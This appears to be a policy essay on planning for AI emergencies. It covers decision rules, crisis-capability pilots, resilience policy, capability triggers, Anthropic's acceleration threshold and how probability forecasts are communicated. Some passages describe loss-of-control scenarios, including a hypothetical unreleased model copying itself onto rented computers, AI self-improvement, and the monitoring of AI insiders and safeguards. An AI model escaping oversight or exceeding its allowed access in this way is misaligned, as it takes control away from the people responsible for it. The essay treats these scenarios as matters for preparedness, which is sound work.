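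Splitting a scenario into several doesn't change the result of minimax regret or the worst-case rule, because neither depends on the number of scenarios. The results do depend on which extreme scenarios are included. Without take-off, both rules favour steady building, so leaving take-off out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Starr's domain criterion, from 1966, which RDM's developers cite as an inspiration, is meant to avoid choosing probabilities. It selects the plan that is best for the largest share of all possible sets of probabilities. For the plans in the table, steady building is best for 58% of the sets, the crash programme for 36% and waiting for 6%.

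But this treats every set of probabilities as deserving equal weight. If a planner averages them all equally, each scenario gets a probability of one third. She then has a probability for take-off after all, and she might have rejected that figure if asked.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that if the evidence is too poor for any one set of probabilities to be correct, a share of the sets is not a probability of anything. They are unsure how persuasive the reply is, and think it fails when planners count futures instead of sets of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

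They also point out that under satisficing, a planner who only wants to stay within the limit could choose a plan that passes in every future even though another plan does better in every future. Planners can easily fix this by first discarding any plan that another beats in every future, but the problem with counting is harder to fix.

The objection seems right, because no rule turns a set of scenarios into a decision without some judgement about which futures deserve attention. But the judgement can be as rough as "take-off is less than 40% likely", and planners can check whether splitting, dropping or reweighting a scenario would change their choice. If it would, they should say so, because the dispute about probabilities then affects the decision.

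### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to apply these ideas to AI emergencies in a pilot published in August, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They say governments usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. The researchers therefore ask what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises.

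It covers four kinds of threat. For each kind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

| Threat | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Does AI act without human approval? |
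| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does AI act without human approval? |

A government capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. The researchers listed 65 capabilities and rated each one they assessed against the scenarios. Three yes-or-no ratings cover whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Two more ratings use three-point scales for how much the capability helps and how much it harms others.

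They then applied five decision rules to the same ratings.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly and has no substitute |
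| Worst-case | Meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI's deployment had the highest share, at 32%. If a fuller study found the same agreement between rules, a government could start coordinating before deciding how much risk to accept.

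All but one of the 13 rated capabilities would usually need preparation. The gap was widest for loss of control and concentration of power, where existing institutions offered less to build on than for biology and cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the capabilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the whole response could fail if even one were missing.

That last finding would affect the choice between steady building and a crash programme. If capacity is worth little until it is nearly complete, a half-finished steady programme gives poor protection in a take-off. If its loss in a take-off were 90 rather than 60, the probability of take-off needed to justify a crash programme would fall from 40% to 25%.

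But the pilot is weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative. The rules also agree in part because all five require a capability to help at least partly.

"No-regret" is also an overstatement. The rule ignores what a capability costs the government, so an expensive team that goes unused for twenty years could still qualify. No plan in the first table is free of regret in the decision theorists' sense, since even steady building wastes 10 if progress is slow.

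The Bayesian objection applies here too. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the more severe, and most of the collection fits the British Take-Off scenario better than Slow Burn. They accept that choosing scenarios without explicit weights still gives some outcomes more weight than others. An American list of emergency capabilities had the same problem in the 2000s because 12 of the 15 scenarios it was based on were about terrorism.

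Most of these disputes don't affect the practical advice. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts the government has at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They consider both measures nearly free, so even an official who gives take-off a 5% chance has little reason to reject them.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they instead recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They think the best approach is to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with harm and recover from it.

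"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. The second builds expertise in government and makes AI companies more transparent. The third provides direct defences, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth spreads AI more widely, for example by encouraging competition and the release of open models, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

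Compromise fails in the fourth group. People who fear superintelligence want few organisations to have powerful AI, so that governments can monitor them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to gain power or do harm, and about many services depending on one flawed model, so they want more organisations to have it. Each side's remedy makes the other side's problem worse, and a compromise could leave a country badly protected against both.

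In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Thompson agreed with their argument about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Restrictions would have to become steadily harsher just to preserve that lead.

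Narayanan and Kapoor would focus defenses on the later steps of an attack. Someone with an AI-designed pathogen still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have neglected them because they require laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the executive.

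The argument for resilience is persuasive for biology and cyberattacks, where society has several chances to stop an attacker. Even there, a few months' delay is useful if defenders use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give them that time. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because resilience depends on society surviving the first shock in good enough shape to learn from it, and people who expect a rapid take-off doubt that it would.

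Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for this by saying that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a break, such as AI improving itself. He said this in July, four months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The doubling makes such a break harder to dismiss as a remote possibility, though it is not yet the break he had in mind.

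In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November that will regularly test for self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research. Kapoor and his colleagues still call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

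For now, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue even the fourth group of policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice works for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but not for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A minister who is unsure which side is right therefore has more reason to delay an open release than a DNA-screening programme, which she can cancel later.

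## Indicators and triggers for changing a plan

A minister can expand an emergency team or cancel a screening programme later, but only if somebody notices in time that circumstances have changed. In adaptive planning, planners immediately start measures that help in every scenario. They then choose indicators, which are observable quantities that show which scenario is becoming more likely, and set triggers, which are the indicator values at which particular actions begin. For example, a government could name a lead agency for AI emergencies today and commit to recruiting a full team once AI's time horizon passes a stated number of hours.

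### How flood planners do it

The best-documented version comes from flood defence. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues named it Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Planners first work out the conditions in which the present policy will stop meeting its goals. Suppose a sea barrier can cope with one more metre of sea-level rise. It will last 200 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years if it rises 20. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree that the barrier will be inadequate once the rise exceeds one metre.

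The planners do the same for each measure that could come next, then draw a metro-style map of which measures can follow which. The map shows which first steps keep later options open. Finally, they choose a route and set triggers early enough to build each new measure before the old one fails. The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands against floods and drought, plans this way. By law it has its own commissioner and fund, so someone has a duty to watch the indicators and the money to respond.

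The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames Estuary, adopted in 2012, follows the same logic. Its planners thought water levels would probably rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but could not rule out 2.7 metres. They decided to improve the existing walls and the Thames Barrier and reserve land for bigger defences, rather than build for 2.7 metres at once. They also decided to watch ten indicators, including sea level and how often the Barrier closes. In 2023 the Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls through central London from 2065 to 2050. It plans to choose a long-term replacement for the present system by 2040 and have it working by 2070.

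London can allow thirty years for this because the sea rises slowly and is easy to measure with a tide gauge. The Agency reviews the plan every five years, with a fuller review every ten. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold between five-year reviews. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want monitoring closer to that of financial traders, who follow many indicators in real time.

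### What outsiders can observe

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for AI: AI that can complete multi-week software projects by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments would have to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

Anyone can check the software trigger by paying to test a model once it is on sale, but the trigger's wording is ambiguous. By February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although the results were imperfect and the jobs were unusually well specified. That evidence suggests AI had met the trigger before RAND published it, but on METR's measure it had not, since GPT-6 Astra's time horizon seven months later was about one working week. A usable trigger would specify the kind of project, the required success rate and who runs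 the test.

Measurements also arrive late. METR tests public models, sometimes well after their release, and skips some. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The research trigger is much harder to observe. "Half of AI research" could mean half the tasks or half the hours. If AI does 90 tasks that used to take people an hour each, and people still do 10 that take 30 hours each, AI has automated 90% of the tasks but only 23% of the hours. Only the company has the records to calculate either figure. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to adopt standard measures, but they acknowledge that no company wants to go first, because publishing the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

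They also propose five broader indicators. The judgements about visibility in this table are not theirs.

| RAND's indicator | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Test scores of released models | Whether the developer trained for the test |
| Automation of AI research | Company statements and occasional outside reviews | Most of the underlying records |
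| Economic value | Productivity and employment statistics, months late | How much of a change comes from AI |
| Investment in computing | Company accounts and data-centre construction | The cost and purpose of each training run |
| Abilities relevant to national security | Published results from government testers | Models that developers have not shared, and secret results |

Investment is the easiest of these to follow, but it reflects what companies hope to achieve more than what their AI can do. Test scores relate more directly to the danger but are easier to distort. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced its o3 model's performance. A government would do better to tie its triggers to tests whose questions the developers have never seen.

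### How early a trigger must come

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If the response takes *L* months and the indicator doubles every *D* months, the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) while the government prepares, so the trigger must be set at the dangerous level divided by that factor. For a 12-month response, the factor is about 3.3 if the indicator doubles every seven months and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

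Suppose officials think AI becomes dangerous when it can do month-long tasks (167 hours of work). The table shows the highest safe trigger, depending on how long the response takes.

| Length of response | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 112 hours | 77 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 5 hours |
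| 24 months | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours was below the 12-month trigger at the slower rate but more than twice the trigger at the faster one. At the faster rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027, months before a government that began a 12-month response in September 2026 would finish. Models probably passed the faster rate's 17-hour trigger in spring 2026, but officials would have struggled to tell because 17 hours was near the limit of what METR could measure reliably.

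The response time has to include every delay before work begins. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, evaluators take one month to test it, and ministers take two months to decide (all invented figures), a 12-month response becomes an 18-month one. At the faster rate, the trigger then falls from 17 hours to 5. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, officials should also halve the trigger. The horizon rises in jumps as new models are released, so one release can use up much of the remaining margin.

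Mengesha and colleagues point out a further obstacle in Britain, where the National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. If responding to a risk takes two years, the risk enters the assessment only when work on the response should already be starting.

With triggers this low, shortening the response helps more than improving the forecast. Cutting the response from 12 months to four raises the trigger at the faster rate from 17 hours to 77 hours, which AI might not reach until around the end of 2026. Officials can shorten the response by doing much of the slow work in advance, such as drafting emergency powers and agreeing which staff other departments will lend. If the response takes two years, OpenAI's o3 already passed the trigger for the faster rate in 2025, so a government worried about that rate has no reason to wait for a signal.

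### If-then commitments

AI companies set triggers too. In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the measures it will take if its AI gains that capability (the "then"). For example, it might promise stronger protection against theft for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Like the Thames plan, this settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

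Mengesha and colleagues trace the idea to a proposal intended for nation-states, though leading developers adopted it voluntarily. Anthropic published its commitments in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thresholds differ substantially between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a company has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues expect commercial pressure to override voluntary restraint unless governments can verify and enforce the commitments.

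Governments also need to decide in advance what they will do when a trigger is met. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off.

### Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be met in two ways under the company's policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of normal progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up and the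 trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

By then, Anthropic and METR had published or exchanged several readings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the private version of Anthropic's August report.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Speed-up of less than 2 |
| August | The same report, private version | Just below 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
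| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | The prospectus, amended again | Threshold met |

On 6 November Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic agreed that it had, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

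There is a good case for letting a forecast set off a trigger, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The lead-time calculation also supports using forecasts, since setting a trigger well below the dangerous level only makes sense if someone expects growth to continue.

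As Zinner quotes it, "expect" comes with no date and no probability. METR calculated that figures in the private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But a company at 1.97 that foresaw further acceleration could reasonably have *expected* to reach 2 and declared the threshold met in August. It could also have waited for a released model to show the doubling. Outsiders could not have proved either decision wrong. They can't check the November decision either, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

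A company could commit to acting when it sees at least a 50% chance that progress on a named index over the next 12 months will be twice a published baseline. After a few years, outsiders could score such forecasts for accuracy. They could not stop a company from lowering its stated probability to 45% to avoid acting, but the lower figure would be on the record.

Anthropic defined its response less clearly than the trigger for it. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI-development activity and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. At least one planned measure was ready in time. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. But in the November prospectus Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting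 the threshold. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June the company had urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

The announcement would have been a poor trigger for a government. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so officials would have had to read a share prospectus to learn of it. A 12-month response begun that day would be ready in November 2027, which may be too late, because Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all AI research at some point in 2027.

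### False alarms and disputed readings

An indicator can change for reasons other than the trend it is meant to track. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter. But 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after heavy rain, and only nine were to keep out the sea. A planner who looked only at the total might have ordered a new barrier decades too early.

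Waiting for several indicators to signal danger before acting prevents some false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real danger. Suppose each indicator misses a real danger 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time (invented figures), and that their errors are independent.

| Act when... | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 20% | 10% |
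| Either of two fires | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two fire | 36% | 1% |
| At least two of three fire | 10% | 3% |

Acting when two of three indicators cross their thresholds leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings than relying on one, if the indicators are independent. AI indicators seldom are. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index share a bias towards computer-scored tasks, so both would exaggerate the danger from AI that is good at such tasks but poor at judgement. Combining test scores with spending on chips and interviews with researchers would give more protection against shared errors.

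Even when an indicator is accurate, people can disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic extends well to either side of the threshold of 2. The baseline matters too, because Anthropic's policy also compares progress with the fastest extended pace the company has seen without significant help from AI. If that pace was 1.2 times the average (an invented figure), progress at twice the average is only about 1.7 times the fastest. Planners can agree beforehand which end of a range counts. If delay would do more harm than a false alarm, they should use the top end. Under that rule, Anthropic's private report might already have been enough to trigger a change of plan in August.

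Someone independent also has to read the indicator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR could at least reveal whether its findings depended significantly on hidden evidence. Outside criticism can have some effect without legal force. METR's evaluators judged in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A regulator with a legal right to the data could act on evidence that it kept secret, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

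Reaching a threshold also gives people a reason to move it. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, yet Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Sometimes an indicator stops being informative. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models. Anthropic also put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes marked-up copies showing each change, but publishing changes doesn't prevent a company from weakening a threshold just before reaching it.

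A stricter policy could delay any change to a threshold by six months, or treat a threshold as crossed whenever the test for it stops working. The second rule would cause frequent false alarms, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to prompt a reassessment rather than act as automatic "trip wires", because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which one will go off. But a reassessment can end without action. A government could make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as calling up an interim emergency team, and give ministers 30 days to adopt the expensive ones or publicly refuse them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a fifth in 30 days and more than triple during a six-month inquiry.

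## Presenting forecasts to decision-makers

A minister with 30 days to adopt or refuse an emergency measure will probably read only a page or two about why the trigger went off. If those pages call an AI disaster "a real possibility", one minister may take that to mean a 5% chance and another 50%. Most research on avoiding such misunderstandings comes from intelligence analysis and climate science.

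### Words that mean different numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the wording, said about 65%. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

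The board members had agreed on the wording but not on how likely the outcome was. They could have discovered this by writing down their odds privately before they discussed the draft. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) recommend this step in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

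Kent tried to fix the meanings of probability terms with a table of five levels, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement on other terms.

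*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the official scale of probability terms that American intelligence agencies now have. The IPCC has a different one. The table shows the narrowest standard term on each scale for the same probability.

| Probability | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
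| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 3% | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |

An intelligence analyst and a climate scientist working together on an AI report could therefore mislead each other even if both followed their training.

### How readers interpret the scales

A scale that defines probability terms helps only if readers know and use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities the IPCC's authors meant in 13 sentences. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could consult the IPCC's table of meanings at any time, and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each term.

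| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

At least half the readers took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance or more when the sentence included no numbers. Some sentences contained confusing double negatives, but the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

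Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of readings outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, but those 41% were wrong even though the correct range was in front of the reader. Access to the separate table helped less. A glossary at the back of an AI report would probably do little for a minister who doesn't consult it.

The pattern also holds outside the United States. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that readers across 24 countries and 17 languages took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's meanings 27% of the time with words alone and 40% with numbers added, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

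*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommends printing a numerical range beside every probability term and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues derived new boundaries from the way Americans use the words, then tested them on British and Australian readers. Agreement between readers' interpretations and the definitions rose from 26% to about 40%. Part of that gain may be automatic, because Budescu thought the IPCC's outer categories were too narrow, and readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within wider ones.

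All these readers were members of the public. Officials who use a scale every week may do better, although Kent's board suggests that expertise alone is not enough. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also adjust their interpretation of the words to how bad the outcome would be, so they might read "unlikely" as one probability for a delayed chip shipment and another for human extinction.

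### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two averages was small enough to be due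 to chance.

The next table combines the results of the four online experiments. It gives each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore slightly reduced people's trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in its source. The verbal warning reduced trust more, perhaps because it didn't tell people how large the error might be. That can't be the whole explanation, because verbal warnings still reduced trust more than ranges overall in the second experiment, where some people read that the figure could be "slightly" higher or lower.

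The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Of the 1,531 readers who answered the survey, some saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9%", with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not differ detectably between the versions. The results also held in an experiment on migration figures, a contested subject, where supporters and opponents of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

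These experiments are good evidence that a department can publish a range without losing the public's trust, at least for statistics about the present. AI forecasts are a harder case because their ranges span decades, and a large body of research finds that people dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. The experiments also measured trust immediately after reading, so they can't show whether people later forgive a forecaster who gave a range more readily than one who gave a single date. This matters for AI, where median forecasts have moved by years within months.

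### Probability and confidence

An expert panel's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 is based on much weaker evidence than a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, which draws on thousands of past forecasts. The same panel might say 30% or 70% next summer.

The IPCC distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Confidence is rated from "very low" to "very high". IPCC authors should state a likelihood only when confidence is high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that instead. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Readers may suspect that a headline forecast of 50% for AGI also means that nobody knows.

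Applied strictly, these rules would remove the number from nearly every forecast of AGI. Kent had a similar rule, and reserved the word "possible", without a number, for important events whose odds he could not estimate. This is honest, but "possible, limited evidence, low agreement" is little help to a minister who has to set a budget.

The American intelligence rules suit AI forecasts better. They call for both a likelihood and a level of confidence but forbid putting the two in one sentence, because a sentence such as "There is low confidence that AGI is likely by 2030" could mean either that the evidence is poor or that AGI probably won't arrive by then. ODNI also tells analysts to explain the sources of uncertainty and not to avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. An unexplained confidence level is not much use. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002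 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

When forecasting AI, a forecaster could show how confident they are by stating how far their estimate might move in a year. For someone planning a budget, "30%, and my estimate could easily be 15% or 50% by next December" is more useful than "30%, low confidence".

### Why officials leave forecasts unused

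American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. But one official estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why a forecasting project had failed. Fifteen mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 a lack of interest among decision-makers and 12 a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and only two said the methods were hard to follow. These counts are rough because many interviewees had links to forecasting projects, and the researchers drew the counts from answers about how to make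 future projects last, not why this one had failed.

Interviewees often complained that forecasts weren't relevant. One said that most big foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but checking it for a particular choice requires first working out the break-even probability. Sarma and colleagues blame the low uptake partly on forecasts that don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. Conditional forecasts can show this.

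Officials may also need help at an earlier stage. A former Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting argues in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. The former official has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph, and warns that a minister's office may send back a raw percentage as too technical. This is the opinion of one insider whose organisation runs forecasting workshops for governments, but it fits the American interviews.

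Even a relevant forecast can come too late. A survey and interviews for the Institute for Government's *Rapid policy making* (2025) found that British officials who had to make policy quickly were often unsure what ministers wanted or who had the authority to decide, and some skipped a proper comparison of the options. They would have had little time to commission a forecast, which suggests why ODNI requires analysts to keep track of their customers' schedules. Forecasts can also come too early, as they did in a project described in *Forecasting in the Czech public administration*. The project's organisers warn that officials who spend a long time developing questions and then can't act on the answers yet may be put off forecasting altogether.

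The American market also lacked a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the main national estimates, took it on and then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency decided that running a finished system was not its job, and the funding expired. Interviewees thought a senior champion could have saved the market. Fifteen of the 25 favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports, though others expected analysts to comply only as a formality.

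Fear of blame may also discourage numerical forecasts. An analyst who writes "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, while one who writes "20%" leaves a record and looks wrong to many people if the event occurs. Some interviewees thought middle managers feared leaving that record. Judging analysts on many forecasts together would be fairer, but a minister facing an angry parliament will be asked about only one.

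The British government launched a similar internal forecasting tournament in April 2020, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The former Treasury official writes that Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market. This was presumably the same project, so high participation did not keep it open.

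Officials may have some good reasons to be indifferent to forecasts. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* reviews the evidence and finds that the best forecasters seem only slightly better than experts in the subject. Officials who receive only a number also can't question the reasoning behind it. The paper cites Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, who recalled that some of the most useful material he received during the pandemic was qualitative explanation, not forecasts.

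The former Treasury official thinks the main benefit of numbers is that they reveal disagreement. When two people in a meeting both say "likely", they may not notice that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Once they give figures, they can discuss why they differ. That would have helped Kent's board even if none of its members was a good forecaster.

### The year in a title

The title of the scenario *AI 2027* suggests much more certainty about timing than its authors had. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

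Many readers would not expect it, but an event's most likely year can be earlier than its median year, and the event can still be unlikely to happen in that most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen then. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2030, so 2030 is the median year.

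The note did not end the confusion. In January 2026, after Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved later, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. Later that month, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in several articles about its forecasts. Forecasters routinely revise their medians, but to someone who thinks the forecaster has announced a date, a revision looks like a failed prediction being postponed. A few news articles can't show how most readers understood the title, and nobody seems to have surveyed those readers.

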